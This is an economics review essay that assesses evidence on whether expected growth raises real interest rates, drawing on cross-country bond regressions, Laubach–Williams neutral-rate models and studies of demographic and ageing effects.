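The same error can push the slope in the opposite direction when changes in growth forecasts are compared with changes in real rates. In a debt crisis, forecasters cut their growth forecasts while the cost of insuring against default rises. If the bond yield and the insurance cost both rise by one point, the safe real rate has not changed, but the adjusted rate falls by about 1.5 points. Growth forecasts and adjusted rates then fall together, so the slope is positive even if growth has no effect on rates.

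This cannot fully explain the positive slopes. Chow and colleagues also tried simply subtracting the insurance cost, which is close to the correct deduction, and the relation stayed positive and significant. They found that the signs also stay the same when they keep extreme observations, and most of the estimates stay significant, but the size of the slope remains in doubt.

### Did faster growth follow high yields?

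If investors forecast growth reasonably well and demand higher yields when they expect more of it, high real yields should come before fast growth. Chow and colleagues compare yields on inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada with GDP growth over the following 10, 15 and 20 years, and find that higher yields tended to precede faster growth. They use this relation to predict growth over the next decade, but warn against taking the predictions seriously. From a ten-year real yield of 1.6% at the end of 2022, they predict that American growth will average 2.6% a year, and from a yield of −0.2%, that British growth will average 0.7%. If both predictions come from one fitted line, growth was about one percentage point faster for each additional point of yield.

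This adds less support than the plots suggest. The growth periods overlap, so even the ten-year plot for the United States contains little more than two separate decades. The financial crisis of 2008 hit all four countries, and both yields and growth were lower afterwards, so the four together provide not much more evidence than one would. Central banks were also buying bonds on a large scale in those years, which lowered yields independently of growth.

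### An unfinished test of causation

A positive slope could arise without any effect of growth on interest rates. When a financial crisis breaks out, forecasters lower their growth forecasts for the next ten years, and frightened savers buy safe bonds, which lowers real yields. Other influences bias the slope downward. If a government borrows heavily, for example, real rates may rise while forecasters predict slower growth because they expect higher taxes.

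To isolate the effect of growth, Chow and colleagues planned to use news about patents as an instrument. Some new patents are valuable enough to make people expect faster growth. If these patents affect real rates only through expected growth, a rise in real rates after a run of them must be due to expected growth. The patent section of the November 2023 draft describes this plan and ends with the words "In progress".

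The paper is now called *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2025). Its December 2024 abstract still cites the cross-country data as evidence that higher growth expectations cause higher long-term real rates, and does not mention patents. The July 2026 revision of *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi 2025) describes the June 2026 version as finding that medium-term real rates are positively correlated with both expected and realised growth across countries. That description does not mention a patent test either. The 2023 results are also better described as a correlation than as a causal effect.

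Andrews and Farboodi contrast this finding with the modest or negative relations in earlier studies, which use short-term rates, other measures of expected inflation, or both. Better measurement probably explains part of the difference. But the newer data also cover a much shorter period, in which real rates fell almost everywhere.

### When countries share one interest rate

Where capital moves freely between countries, real rates depend on expected growth worldwide. If expected growth rises only in South Korea, the country borrows more from abroad and its real rate barely changes.

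This makes it hard to test the theory by comparing countries. Imagine two countries of equal size that share one real rate, which is 1% plus the average of their expected growth rates. Expected growth in both then falls by one point:

| | Expected growth | Real rate |
|---|---|---|
| Country A, earlier | 4% | 4% |
| Country B, earlier | 2% | 4% |
| Country A, later | 3% | 3% |
| Country B, later | 1% | 3% |

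By construction, one more point of expected world growth raises the real rate by one point. But a regression that pools all four observations gives a slope of 0.2 and explains 20% of the variation in real rates. The slope is 1 with country effects, which compare each country only with its own average, and zero with year effects, which compare countries only at the same date.

Chow and colleagues pool the data in their levels regressions, with one intercept for all countries and dates. A slope of 0.19 is therefore compatible with a true effect of 1 if capital moves freely and movements shared across countries make up about a fifth of the variation in growth forecasts. The regressions in changes remove permanent differences between countries, as country effects would, but none of the regressions includes year effects.

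Adding year effects would not solve the problem, because they would remove every change in world growth from the data, and under free capital movement only those changes should matter. Without year effects, though, a worldwide fall in real rates that has another cause can be mistaken for an effect of growth. The four rows of the table would look exactly the same if growth had no influence on real rates and ageing had lowered them by one point everywhere while growth happened to slow.

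According to an estimate reported by the Brookings Institution, the neutral rate in advanced economies fell from more than 7% in the early 1980s to between 0% and 1.2%. Slower productivity growth is one of the usual explanations, but Obstfeld also lists ageing, the market power of large companies and demand for safe assets, all of which changed in many countries over the same decades.

How much the shared decline in real rates drives the panel results depends on its timing. In the five-year regressions, yields on inflation-linked bonds fell by about a third of a percentage point every five years even where growth forecasts did not change. The intercept captures this average decline, so the average decline cannot create a positive slope. But real rates did not fall at a steady pace. If they fell fastest around 2008, when forecasters everywhere were also cutting their growth forecasts, the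 slope would partly reflect that one episode in many countries.

Borio and colleagues' study of 19 countries separated world growth from each country's deviation from it. It found that after the Second World War, real rates rose slightly with world growth but hardly at all with a country's own deviation. Free capital movement would produce this pattern, but so would a shared trend in real rates that is unrelated to growth.

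Real rates differ between countries partly because some governments restrict capital flows and investors want extra compensation for lending in certain currencies. They can also differ because prices, measured in a common currency, rise faster in one country than in another. If investors expect prices in a fast-growing country to rise by 1% a year relative to prices elsewhere, a foreign lender gains that 1% on top of the interest, so the country's real rate can be one percentage point lower than the rate abroad. Relative prices often rise in poor countries that grow quickly. With free capital movement, countries with higher growth forecasts could therefore have lower real rates, even if faster world growth raised rates everywhere.

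In the model that Hamilton and colleagues cite, the weight on foreign growth depends on the share of imports in consumption, so it is small for the United States and larger for countries that trade more. Yet they find that, over long periods, even the American real rate tends to return to a slow-moving world rate, which is close to the median of countries' thirty-year average real rates.

### How many independent observations are there?

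The regressions on linked bonds use between 183 and 418 observations, and those on nominal bonds between 890 and 2,036. Both samples contain far fewer independent observations than this, because successive ten-year forecasts overlap, as the ten-year averages in the historical studies do.

Changes over five years overlap in the same way. If all fourteen countries with inflation-linked bonds contribute equally to the 183 observations, each has about 13. With two surveys a year, 13 five-year changes cover about eleven years, which is enough for only two non-overlapping five-year periods.

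Chow and colleagues use Newey–West standard errors, which allow for errors that persist from one survey to the next. This common method works well when the data cover many times the length of the overlap, but with two or three separate periods per country it tends to make estimates look too precise. In its usual form, it also does not allow for errors that many countries share at the same date, as could happen when investors worldwide rush into safe bonds.

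The second omission could matter a lot. Suppose the correlation between any two of the fourteen countries is 0.5, both for growth forecasts and for the unexplained parts of real rates. The true standard errors would then be about twice those from a method that treats countries as independent. The slope of 0.41 for changes over two years (reported standard error 0.15) would no longer be distinguishable from zero, though the slope of 0.60 in levels (standard error 0.08) still would be. The actual correlations may be higher or lower, so this is only a guide to how fragile each result is.

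All sixteen slopes are positive, but they are not independent evidence, because they come from the same surveys and largely the same bonds, and GDP forecasts move closely with consumption forecasts. Still, random error alone would not usually produce a slope as large as 0.60 in levels, even after a generous correction, so there is probably a positive association in these data.

### Reading growth forecasts from real yields

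The slope measures how much higher the real rate is when growth forecasts are one point higher. Inferring expected growth from bond yields requires the reverse slope, which measures how much higher forecast growth is when the real rate is one point higher. In a regression with a single explanatory variable, the reverse slope equals the share of variance explained (R²) divided by the original slope.

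| Sample | Slope | Explained share | Extra forecast growth per point of real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked bonds, GDP, levels | 0.60 | 21% | 0.35 points |
| Linked bonds, consumption, levels | 0.65 | 27% | 0.42 points |
| Linked bonds, consumption, changes over five years | 0.63 | 10% | 0.16 points |
| Nominal bonds, GDP, levels | 0.19 | 1% | 0.05 points |

If the real yield on a country's inflation-linked bonds rises by one percentage point over five years, the best estimate from these data is that forecasters have raised their forecast of consumption growth by about 0.16 points a year, which is too small to notice for most purposes.

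The explained share is low partly because ten-year growth forecasts for rich countries vary little, so it does not imply that a large change in expected growth would have a small effect. If forecasts had ranged from 0% to 10%, the same slope would have explained far more of the variation in real rates. But the data contain no such range, and the rule for extreme observations removes the largest revisions that did occur. Someone using bond yields to judge expectations of transformative AI might want to apply a slope of 0.6 to a rise in growth of ten or twenty percentage points, but that would rely much more on the theory than on these countries' experience.

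The data are a better guide to smaller accelerations in growth, but the effect would be easy to miss. With a slope of 0.6, a rise in expected growth from 2.5% to 5% would raise real yields by 1.5 percentage points. In a podcast interview, Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin, who co-wrote the panel study, said that 5% growth would be astounding but hard to detect in interest rates. He said long-term rates had already risen by about 3.5 percentage points since the depths of the pandemic, probably because of monetary policy.

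## How do estimates of the neutral rate use growth?

The best-known estimates of the neutral rate, r*, assume that it depends on trend growth. They show both falling for decades, but because they assume the link, they cannot be used to test it. Methods that do not assume the link also find a large fall in r* before 2020, but they do not show how much of that fall was caused by slower growth.

### Why economists have to estimate r*

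In 1993 the economist John Taylor proposed a formula for setting the Federal Reserve's interest rate, now known as the Taylor rule:

nominal rate = r* + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 2%) + 0.5 × output gap

The output gap is the percentage by which GDP exceeds its natural level, which is the most the economy can produce without inflation rising. Because the neutral rate, r*, can't be observed, Taylor assumed it was 2% and noted that this was close to the economy's trend growth of 2.2%.

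A central bank that follows Taylor's formula and does not notice a fall in r* will keep inflation below its target. Laubach and Williams (2015), in *Measuring the Natural Rate of Interest Redux*, work through an example in which the true r* is 1% but the bank still assumes 2%. The formula then keeps the real rate too high until inflation has dropped to zero, two points below the target.

The simplest estimate of r* is an average of past real rates. The real federal funds rate averaged about 2% over the fifty years to 2015, the value Taylor had assumed. But an average works only if r* stays constant and policy errors cancel out. Inflation climbed under the loose policy of the 1970s and fell sharply under the tight policy of the early 1980s, so an average over either period would mostly reflect Federal Reserve policy.

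### The Laubach–Williams model

Inflation and output therefore contain information about r* that interest rates alone do not. In *Measuring the Natural Rate of Interest*, Laubach and Williams (2003) built a model that uses this information to estimate r*. With Kathryn Holston, they later produced a simpler version that also covers Canada and the euro area. The latest version, in Holston, Laubach and Williams (2023), *Measuring the Natural Rate of Interest after COVID-19*, corrects for the extreme swings in output during the pandemic.

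The simpler version uses only GDP, inflation and a short-term interest rate. Its first equation explains output:

output gap = effect of the last two quarters' output gaps − 0.075 × (r − r*) + shock

Here r − r* is the average difference between the real rate and r* over the previous two quarters, and 0.075 is the estimate for the United States. A real rate one percentage point above r* lowers output by only 0.075% in the next quarter. If the rate stays there, the effect grows to about 1.2% over several years.

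The second equation explains inflation:

inflation = average of past inflation + 0.074 × last quarter's output gap + shock

Output above its natural level pushes inflation up, and output below it pulls inflation down. The third equation brings in growth:

r* = c·g + z

Trend growth, g, is the growth rate of natural output. When it rises by one point, r* rises by c points, so c plays the same role as 1/σ in the Ramsey rule. The term z covers everything else that moves r*, including impatience, ageing, government borrowing and demand for safe assets. Both g and z follow random walks. Each quarter's value equals the last one plus an unpredictable change, so nothing in the model pulls r* back to a normal level.

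Natural output, g and z are unobserved. Economists estimate them with the Kalman filter, which forecasts output and inflation each quarter and then adjusts the estimates to account for part of each forecast error. If output is weaker than forecast, the estimate of r* falls a little, because the real rate must have been holding the economy back more than the model implied. If inflation is lower than forecast, the estimate of natural output rises, mostly through a one-off change in its level and only slightly through trend growth.

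### Dividing a fall in r* between growth and everything else

Suppose trend growth is 3%, c is 1 and z is −0.5, so r* is 2.5%. The central bank holds the real rate at 1% for several years. That is 1.5 points below r*, so output should rise above its natural level and inflation should climb. Instead, output grows by 2.4% a year and inflation does not change.

Steady inflation implies that output is near its natural level, so trend growth must have slowed to about 2.4%. It also implies that a real rate of 1% is not stimulating the economy, so r* must have fallen to about 1%. Of this fall of 1.5 points, slower growth accounts for c times 0.6 points, and z takes up the rest:

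| Value of c | Fall due to growth | Fall due to z |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.3 |

No data series measures z. It is a residual, and its size depends on c.

Something similar happened after the 2008 financial crisis. The real federal funds rate was about −1.5%. If r* had stayed near 2%, the real rate would have been 3.5 percentage points below it and output should have rebounded quickly. The rebound was much weaker, and the model's estimate of r* fell to 0.5% by mid-2009 and to about zero by the end of 2010. Trend growth fell from around 3% to about 2.25% within a few years.

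### How much of the decline the models assign to growth

In the 2003 paper, Laubach and Williams estimated c and found that r* moved roughly one for one with trend growth. In their 2015 update, they estimated c at 1.3. Holston, Laubach and Williams fixed c at 1 in their 2017 version instead of estimating it. In 2023 they estimated it again and got values close to 1 in all three economies.

Multiplying c by the fall in trend growth gives the part of the decline in r* that the 2023 version assigns to growth:

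| 1990 to 2019 | c | Fall in trend growth | Part of the fall in r* due to growth | Total fall in r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.14 | 1.1 points | 1.3 points | 2.6 points |
| Canada | 1.13 | 1.6 points | 1.8 points | 1.9 points |
| Euro area | 0.98 | 1.5 points | 1.5 points | 2.1 points |

Slower growth accounts for about half of the decline in the United States, 70% in the euro area and nearly all of it in Canada. If c were fixed at 1, as in the 2017 version, the same slowdown in American trend growth would account for 1.1 points of the 2.6-point decline. In the 2015 update of the older model, the estimate of r* fell from 3.4% in 1990 to −0.2% in early 2015, and slower growth accounts for 1.5 of those 3.6 points.

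These shares are much less certain than they look in the table. The standard error of c for the United States is about 0.33, so a 95% confidence interval runs from 0.5 to 1.8. Even if the estimates of trend growth and r* were exactly right, growth could account for anything from a fifth to three quarters of the US decline in r*. For the euro area, the standard error is as large as c itself, so we cannot rule out that growth has no effect there.

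### The width of the error bands

Holston and colleagues estimate that American r* was 0.8% in the first half of 2023, with a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about −2.3% to 3.9%. With inflation at its 2% target, the Federal Reserve would need a negative nominal rate to support the economy if r* were at the bottom of that range, and a nominal rate of almost 6% to be neutral if r* were at the top. The standard error is 2 points for Canada and 5.2 points for the euro area, where the interval is roughly −10% to 10%.

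The bands are so wide because the real rate's effect on output is small and steady, which makes it hard to separate from quarterly shocks. In the American estimates, a typical shock moves output by 0.45%. The real rate would have to be six percentage points away from r* to move output as much in one quarter. The 2017 version also covered Britain, but with more recent data the relation between real rates and output there became so weak that Holston and colleagues stopped publishing a British estimate.

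Estimating how much r* varies over time is also hard. Standard methods tend to understate how much g and z change, and sometimes estimate that they don't change at all. Holston and colleagues avoid this by fixing the variability of each in a separate step before they estimate the rest of the model. A different choice at that step would make the estimated path of r* smoother or more volatile.

Kiley (2015), in *What Can the Data Tell Us About the Equilibrium Real Interest Rate?*, used Bayesian methods, which start from a range of values that the economist considers plausible and revise it as far as the data justify. Kiley found that output, inflation, unemployment and real rates move together too weakly to give a precise estimate of r*. The data changed the initial range little, so the results depended heavily on Kiley's starting assumptions.

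### Can the model test the link with growth?

The New York Fed updates the estimates every quarter on its page *Measuring the Natural Rate of Interest*, which plots r* and trend growth together and describes trend growth as a driver of r*. With c fixed at 1, a one-point fall in estimated trend growth lowers estimated r* by one point unless z also changes. The two lines would therefore tend to fall together even if growth had no effect on real rates, so their shared decline is not by itself evidence that slower growth lowered interest rates.

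The versions that estimate c are less circular, because the estimate could have been zero. The US estimate is about 3.5 standard errors above zero, which would normally be strong evidence of a link between growth and the neutral rate.

However, the estimates of g and r* both come from the behaviour of output. Suppose a banking crisis leaves households and firms with heavy debts, and output grows slowly for years despite low real rates. The slow growth lowers the estimate of g, and the weak response to low rates lowers the estimate of r*. Because the debts lower both estimates, the estimated c may reflect the debts rather than an effect of growth. The data also contain only one long decline, in which trend growth and r* have both drifted down since the 1960s, so Borio and colleagues' warning about trends that happen to coincide applies here too.

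Laubach and Williams report that their model fits the data significantly worse without z, when r* depends only on trend growth. They also replaced GDP with GDP per person, the measure that the Ramsey rule calls for, and their estimates of r* barely changed. That result does not show that population growth is irrelevant to real rates, because z can absorb the difference between the two measures.

### What happens without the growth link

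The 2015 update includes two experiments that change the role of growth. In the first, Laubach and Williams took natural output from another model and let r* follow a random walk unconnected to growth. In the second, they kept the connection but made z temporary, so that only growth could change r* permanently.

| Version | r* in 1990 | r* in 2007 | r* in early 2015 | Total fall | Part due to growth |
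|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model, c = 1.3 | 3.4% | 2.1% | −0.2% | 3.6 points | 1.5 points |
| No growth link | 4.1% | 2.4% | −1.4% | 5.5 points | None |
| Temporary z, c = 2.0 (long-run r*) | 3.3% | 2.6% | 0.8% | 2.5 points | 2.5 points |

All three versions show a large decline, so the decline does not depend on assuming that growth matters. The share of the decline attributed to growth ranges from none to all, and in the last two rows the assumptions determine that share.

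Interest rates and output after 2008 point to a big fall in r*. In the last row, where z can no longer produce a lasting fall, the estimate of c rises from 1.3 to 2.0 so that the same slowdown in growth accounts for more of the fall. An estimate of c therefore measures the effect of growth only if the assumptions about z are right, and nobody has a way to check them.

In 2023, Holston and colleagues ran a similar experiment for the United States, using the Congressional Budget Office's figures for natural output and leaving out the growth link. Estimated r* was well below zero in the decade before the pandemic, compared with 1% in 2019 in their main version. This experiment and the first one, from 2015, also change the estimated output gap, and that change, rather than the missing growth link, may explain the lower r*.

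### Estimates that do not assume a link

Some methods estimate the trend in real rates directly from the data. Laubach and Williams applied several standard filters, which separate slow movements in a series from fast ones, and all of them gave a trend of about −1.5% in 2015. The filters count any low rate that lasts for years as part of the trend, so they cannot distinguish a low r* from a long period of loose policy.

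Other statistical models are more flexible or use different data. Thomas Lubik and Christian Matthes, working with the Richmond Fed, use the same three data series as Holston and colleagues but let the relations among them change over time, according to RSM, a consultancy. Their estimate for mid-2015 was 0.5%, somewhat above Laubach and Williams's. Marco Del Negro and co-authors estimate the lasting component of real rates from bond returns, inflation and long-run survey forecasts, and in related work they attribute part of its decline to convenience yields. Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's research blog, reports that a model of this kind gives a 2024 r* of 0.46% for the United States and 0.31% for the world, about one percentage point higher than before the pandemic.

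Surveys provide estimates of r* without a model. Four times a year, the Federal Reserve's policymakers state what interest rate they expect in the long run, and subtracting their 2% inflation target gives an estimate of r*. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Longer Run FOMC Summary of Economic Projections for the Fed Funds Rate*, the median long-run rate was 4.3% in January 2012, which implies an r* of 2.3%. The median rate had fallen to about 2.5% before the pandemic and has since risen to 3.1%. Private forecasters give similar figures. In *Survey Measures of the Natural Rate of Interest*, Hartley (2026) estimates r* from central banks' surveys of market participants in the United States, the euro area, Britain and Canada, and finds that these estimates also fell before the pandemic.

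Survey answers are not a clean test of the theory either, since respondents may believe in it. In a March 2026 speech, Anna Paulson, president of the Philadelphia Fed, gave long-run nominal rates for several scenarios of productivity growth. She paired growth of 1% to 1.5% a year with a rate of about 2.5%, growth of 2.25% with 3.1%, and noticeably faster growth with 3.5%. Between the first two scenarios, one extra point of growth adds 0.5 to 0.8 points to r*. If other policymakers reason this way, their estimates of r* will move with their growth forecasts whether or not real rates do.

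The main alternative is to estimate the neutral rate from bond yields. *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) compares four models that use the prices of inflation-linked Treasury bonds. Each model subtracts the term premium from the bonds' yields, and two also adjust for how hard the bonds are to sell. What remains is the average short-term real rate that investors expect between five and ten years from now.

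None of the four estimates uses growth data, and all are available daily, so Christensen and Rudebusch can use them in an event study of news about AI and government borrowing. But the models must also estimate the term premium, and different assumptions about it produce different results. The highest and lowest of the four estimates typically differ by about one percentage point, although all four rose by about a point from their lows in 2020 or 2021.

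Williams doubts that bond markets provide better information about r* than macroeconomic models do. In Liberty Street Economics (2025), he and Sophia Cho report that market-based measures do not help predict future real rates once the model estimates are taken into account. Williams is defending his own model, but the test is reasonable.

### The latest values

The St. Louis Fed's *Comparing the FOMC's Estimate of R-Star with Alternative Estimates* (2026) compares six measures of the U.S. neutral rate. Some of its figures appear below, along with the policymakers' median and the statistical model from the New York Fed blog. Newsquawk, a financial news service, reported that the median was unchanged in June 2026.

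| Method | Growth link built in? | r* | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical trend model | No | 0.46% | 2024 |
| Holston–Laubach–Williams | Yes | Just under 1% | Late 2025 |
| Policymakers' median | Not formally | 1.1% | June 2026 |
| Average of the St. Louis Fed's six measures | One or more of the six | 1.43% | Late 2025 |
| Market real rate for ten years, starting in ten years | No | Just over 3% | Late 2025 |

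The highest and lowest figures are more than 2.5 percentage points apart. Much of that gap comes from the market rate in the last row, which still includes a term premium. Four of the St. Louis Fed's six measures lie between just under 1% and 1.43%. They agree more closely than the error bands would suggest, but that does not make them precise, because the models use much the same data and could be wrong in the same way.

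The disagreement is large enough to change whether monetary policy looks tight or loose. In August 2026 the federal funds rate was between 3.50% and 3.75%. With inflation at 2%, the Holston–Laubach–Williams estimate implies a neutral nominal rate of just under 3%, which would mean policy was tight by more than half a point. The market rate implies a neutral rate of just over 5%, which would mean policy was loose by about one and a half points.

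Economists at the Federal Reserve disagree in the same way. Kitco's *One neutral rate estimate suggests Fed's policy stance is accommodative, paper says* (2026) reports that policy was about half a percentage point tight by policymakers' own long-run estimates, but loose according to Vasco Cúrdia of the San Francisco Fed. Cúrdia estimates a medium-run natural rate, which also responds to shocks that will fade over a few years. In the San Francisco Fed's *Assessing a Medium-Run Natural Rate of Interest*, he describes how this measure would have implied earlier rate cuts during the pandemic. The medium-run rate can differ from long-run r* even if both estimates are correct.

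The methods also give different estimates of how much r* has risen since the pandemic. Bond models and the statistical trend model show a rise of about one point, and the policymakers' median rose by 0.6 points. The Holston–Laubach–Williams estimate rose by only a quarter of a point between 2019 and 2024, according to MNI's *R-Star Likely Rose Post-Pandemic*, a report on another post that Williams co-wrote. The growth link probably explains little of this difference. In the 2023 version of that model, American trend growth was 0.2 points lower than in 2019, which would have lowered r* by only about 0.2 points.

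## Do real rates follow productivity growth or population growth?

Since the late nineteenth century, real rates in the United States have tended to be higher when hours worked grew faster, but not when productivity did. In two models, changes in population and employment alone lowered real rates by 1.25 to 1.5 percentage points over recent decades. The same changes slow GDP growth, so part of the correlation between growth and real rates may not come from savers expecting to become richer.

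The Holston–Laubach–Williams model ties the neutral rate to the trend growth of total output. Output can grow because people work more hours or produce more per hour. If hours grow by 1% a year and output per hour by 2%, output grows by about 3%. A baby boom, immigration or a rise in the number of women with jobs adds hours. A new technology can raise output per hour without adding hours. If real rates respond only to hours, a technological boom would leave bond yields unchanged.

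In theory, the answer depends on the model. In the Ramsey rule, faster productivity growth raises the real rate but faster population growth does not. In the Solow model, where households always save the same share of their income, both raise it equally. Suppose households save a quarter of their income, a third of all income goes to the owners of capital, and 5% of capital wears out each year. If hours worked grow by 1% a year and productivity by 2%, capital earns about 5.7% in the long run. If hours stop growing, firms need less new equipment, but households still save the same share of their income. Capital becomes more plentiful relative to labour, and its return falls to 4.3%. A one-point fall in productivity growth would have the same effect.

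### American data since 1890

Lunsford and West (2019), in *Some Evidence on Secular Drivers of US Safe Real Rates*, compare the real rate with more than 30 variables that might influence it, mostly using data from 1890 to 2016. They calculate the real rate by subtracting expected inflation from the interest rate on safe short-term loans, which from 1934 are three-month Treasury bills. They set expected inflation to zero before 1914 and afterwards forecast it from the previous twenty years of inflation.

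Lunsford and West isolate slow movements in two ways. They average the real rate and each variable over ten years and correlate the averages. They also use a filter designed by Ulrich Müller and Mark Watson to remove swings that last less than ten years. They apply the filter once assuming that both series keep returning to a fixed average, and once allowing them to drift for long periods. Allowing for drift is more cautious because it guards against mistaking coincidental trends for a relationship.

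Whichever method they use, the data contain only about twelve separate decades. They therefore report 68% confidence intervals, a much looser standard than the usual 90% or 95%. Even if none of the variables had any relation to the real rate, about a third of these intervals would exclude zero. Lunsford and West's 2018 working paper gives these correlations with the real rate:

| Variable | Years | Ten-year averages | Filter, allowing for drift |
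|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in hours worked | 1890–2016 | 0.31 (0.09 to 0.53) | 0.24 (0.05 to 0.43) |
| Growth in hours worked | 1950–2016 | 0.81 (0.76 to 0.87) | 0.36 (0.06 to 0.65) |
| Share of people aged 40–64 | 1890–2016 | −0.43 (−0.61 to −0.25) | −0.26 (−0.55 to −0.23) |
| Share of people aged 40–64 | 1950–2016 | −0.62 (−0.79 to −0.45) | −0.28 (−0.65 to −0.10) |
| Productivity growth | 1890–2016 | −0.55 (−0.64 to −0.45) | −0.31 (−0.50 to −0.08) |
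| Productivity growth | 1950–2016 | −0.23 (−0.46 to −0.01) | −0.18 (−0.46 to 0.06) |
| Growth in consumption per person | 1890–2016 | 0.06 (−0.11 to 0.23) | 0.03 (−0.13 to 0.14) |
| Growth in consumption per person | 1950–2016 | 0.56 (0.40 to 0.72) | 0.31 (0.03 to 0.60) |

Hours growth is positively correlated with the real rate in both periods. The share of people aged 40 to 64 is negatively correlated with it, as theory predicts, because people save most at those ages. Growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that growth in hours and capital does not explain, is negatively correlated with the real rate in every case, although the more conservative interval for the years since 1950 includes zero.

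Growth in consumption per person, the variable in the Ramsey rule, fits real rates better. It has almost no relation to the real rate over the whole period but a positive one since 1950. This gives the rule some support, though consumption per person also grows when a larger share of the population has a job.

The negative correlation between productivity growth and real rates does not show that faster productivity growth lowers real rates. It partly reflects the 1930s and 1940s, when productivity grew quickly and, during the war, the government held interest rates down. Federal debt relative to GDP also has a negative correlation with the real rate over the whole period (−0.59), but few economists would infer that government borrowing lowers interest rates. However, the war years don't fully explain the correlation with productivity growth, because trend productivity growth also rose from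 the mid-1980s to the mid-2000s while the trend real rate fell.

Each correlation also compares the real rate with only one variable. Suppose that an extra point of growth in either hours or productivity adds one point to the real rate, and that hours growth varies twice as much as productivity growth. Suppose also that the two growth rates have a correlation of −0.7, because productivity tends to grow slowly when many new workers arrive. The correlation between productivity growth and the real rate would then be about −0.3, even though faster productivity growth raises the rate.

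Lunsford and West did not expect hours and productivity to have opposite signs, because they have the same effect on the real rate in standard overlapping-generations models. They suspect that hours growth is partly a proxy for the age structure of the population. Hours growth also reflects changes in how much people work. Population growth adds savers as well as workers, so extra saving meets some of the extra demand for capital. When existing residents take jobs or work longer weeks, firms need more capital but the number of savers stays the same.

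The demographic results are the most consistent in the study, but they rest on few episodes. The share of people aged 40 to 64 changes so slowly that its negative correlation with the real rate comes from three long periods when the two moved in opposite directions: from the mid-1900s to the mid-1920s, from 1930 to 1970, and from the mid-1980s to 2016.

### How ageing lowers real rates

Populations age because people have fewer children and live longer. Fewer births mean fewer new workers about twenty years later. Each worker then has more capital, so an extra machine adds less to output and the return on capital falls. Longer lives mean longer retirements, so people save more while they work. Saving also rises when a large generation reaches middle age, because people save more at that age.

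Retirees save less than workers, so when a large generation stops working, total saving falls, which by itself would raise real rates.

*Understanding the New Normal* (Gagnon, Johannsen and López-Salido, 2016) models the US economy using birth, death, migration and employment rates at each age. The main version of the model has no productivity growth, yet its real rate falls by 1.25 percentage points between 1980 and 2015. Lower birth rates and higher employment, especially among women, each account for half a point, and longer lives account for the remaining quarter point.

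They then rerun the model with birth, death and employment rates frozen. When these are frozen at their 1960 levels, the real interest rate does not fall after 1980, but when they are frozen at their 1980 levels, it falls almost as much as in the main version. Most of the decline therefore followed from changes that had already happened by 1980, including the end of the baby boom and the movement of women into paid work, so economists could in principle have predicted it.

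When Gagnon and colleagues add the actual path of productivity growth to their model, the total decline in the real rate hardly changes, but more of it comes after 2008 because the productivity boom of the 1990s keeps the rate up for longer. They still find only a weak connection between technology and real rates over long periods. Before the early 1970s, technology advanced quickly, but actual real rates were well below those in the model.

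Carvalho, Ferrero and Nechio (2016), in *Demographics and Real Interest Rates*, find a similar total fall but explain it differently. In their model of a typical rich country, the real rate falls from 4% in 1990 to about 2.5% in 2014, mostly because people live longer. Slower population growth has little effect. It makes capital more plentiful relative to labour but also raises the ratio of retirees to workers, and these effects nearly cancel.

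The similar totals are therefore weaker confirmation than they appear. Carvalho and colleagues assume that a retiree is equally likely to die at any age, so longer lives encourage all retirees to save. Gagnon and colleagues let the risk of death rise with age. Recent gains in life expectancy then come mostly in old age, when people have already spent much of their wealth, so total saving rises less. This treatment is more realistic, so the effect of longevity is probably closer to their estimate. But their model leaves out deliberate bequests, and they acknowledge that including them would probably make the total decline smaller.

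Auclert, Malmberg and colleagues (2021), in *Demographics, Wealth, and Global Imbalances in the Twenty-First Century*, rely more directly on data. They take the wealth and earnings of each age group from household surveys in 25 countries, then apply population forecasts for 2100, keeping the differences between age groups as they are today. Wealth would rise by 32% relative to GDP, because older people own more and earn less from work.

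The return on wealth then has to fall until people want to hold no more assets than firms and governments supply. In the central case, a one-point fall in the return reduces the wealth people want to hold by about 18% and increases the supply of assets by about 8%:

fall in the return = 32 / (18 + 8) ≈ 1.2 percentage points

Under other assumptions, the fall by 2100 ranges from 0.65 to 3.03 points. The fall is larger when σ is small, because savers then respond less to lower returns. It is also larger when firms find it hard to substitute capital for labour. These figures are for the return on all wealth, including shares and houses, so the effect on government bond yields may differ.

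The survey data also help to judge earlier models, whose estimates for 1970 to 2015 range from less than one percentage point to more than three. According to Auclert and colleagues, age structure affects wealth about three times as strongly in the model with the highest estimate as it does in the surveys. A later version of Gagnon and colleagues' model, with an estimate below one point, matches the surveys well. This favours the lower estimates.

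### Why safe and risky returns diverged

Returns on shares fell much less than bond yields, whereas the two should have fallen together if ageing had simply increased saving. The NZ Herald reports an estimate that the extra return on shares over safe government bonds has risen by 2.5 percentage points since the early 2000s.

Kopecky and Taylor (2022), in *The Savings Glut of the Old*, attribute much of the divergence to the assets older people choose to hold. In their model, households divide their savings between shares and a safe bond. Wealthy households move out of shares as they age, which makes sense because retirees cannot make up a loss by working longer. An ageing population therefore wants more of both assets, especially bonds. The model produces a lower safe rate, a larger gap between returns on shares and bonds, and more wealth relative to income, all of which have occurred. It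 projects a safe rate below zero by 2050.

Slower growth should lower the returns on both shares and bonds, so the wider gap suggests that something else also held down bond yields. This could have been ageing or heavy buying of safe bonds by foreign central banks. In either case, bond yields fell by more than the return on capital, so economists who infer slower growth from bond yields alone will tend to overestimate the slowdown.

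### Will further ageing raise or lower real rates?

Goodhart and Pradhan (2017), in *Demographics will reverse three multi-decade global trends*, expect the effect of population on real rates to reverse. Between the 1980s and the 2000s, the baby boom generation and the entry of China and eastern Europe into world trade caused the largest increase in labour supply in history. Wages in rich countries stagnated and interest rates fell. Now the number of retirees is growing faster than the number of workers, and retirees consume without producing, so saving will fall. Investment will also fall as populations age, they argue, but by less than saving, because firms will respond to scarce labour by investing in equipment that replaces workers. Real rates must therefore rise.

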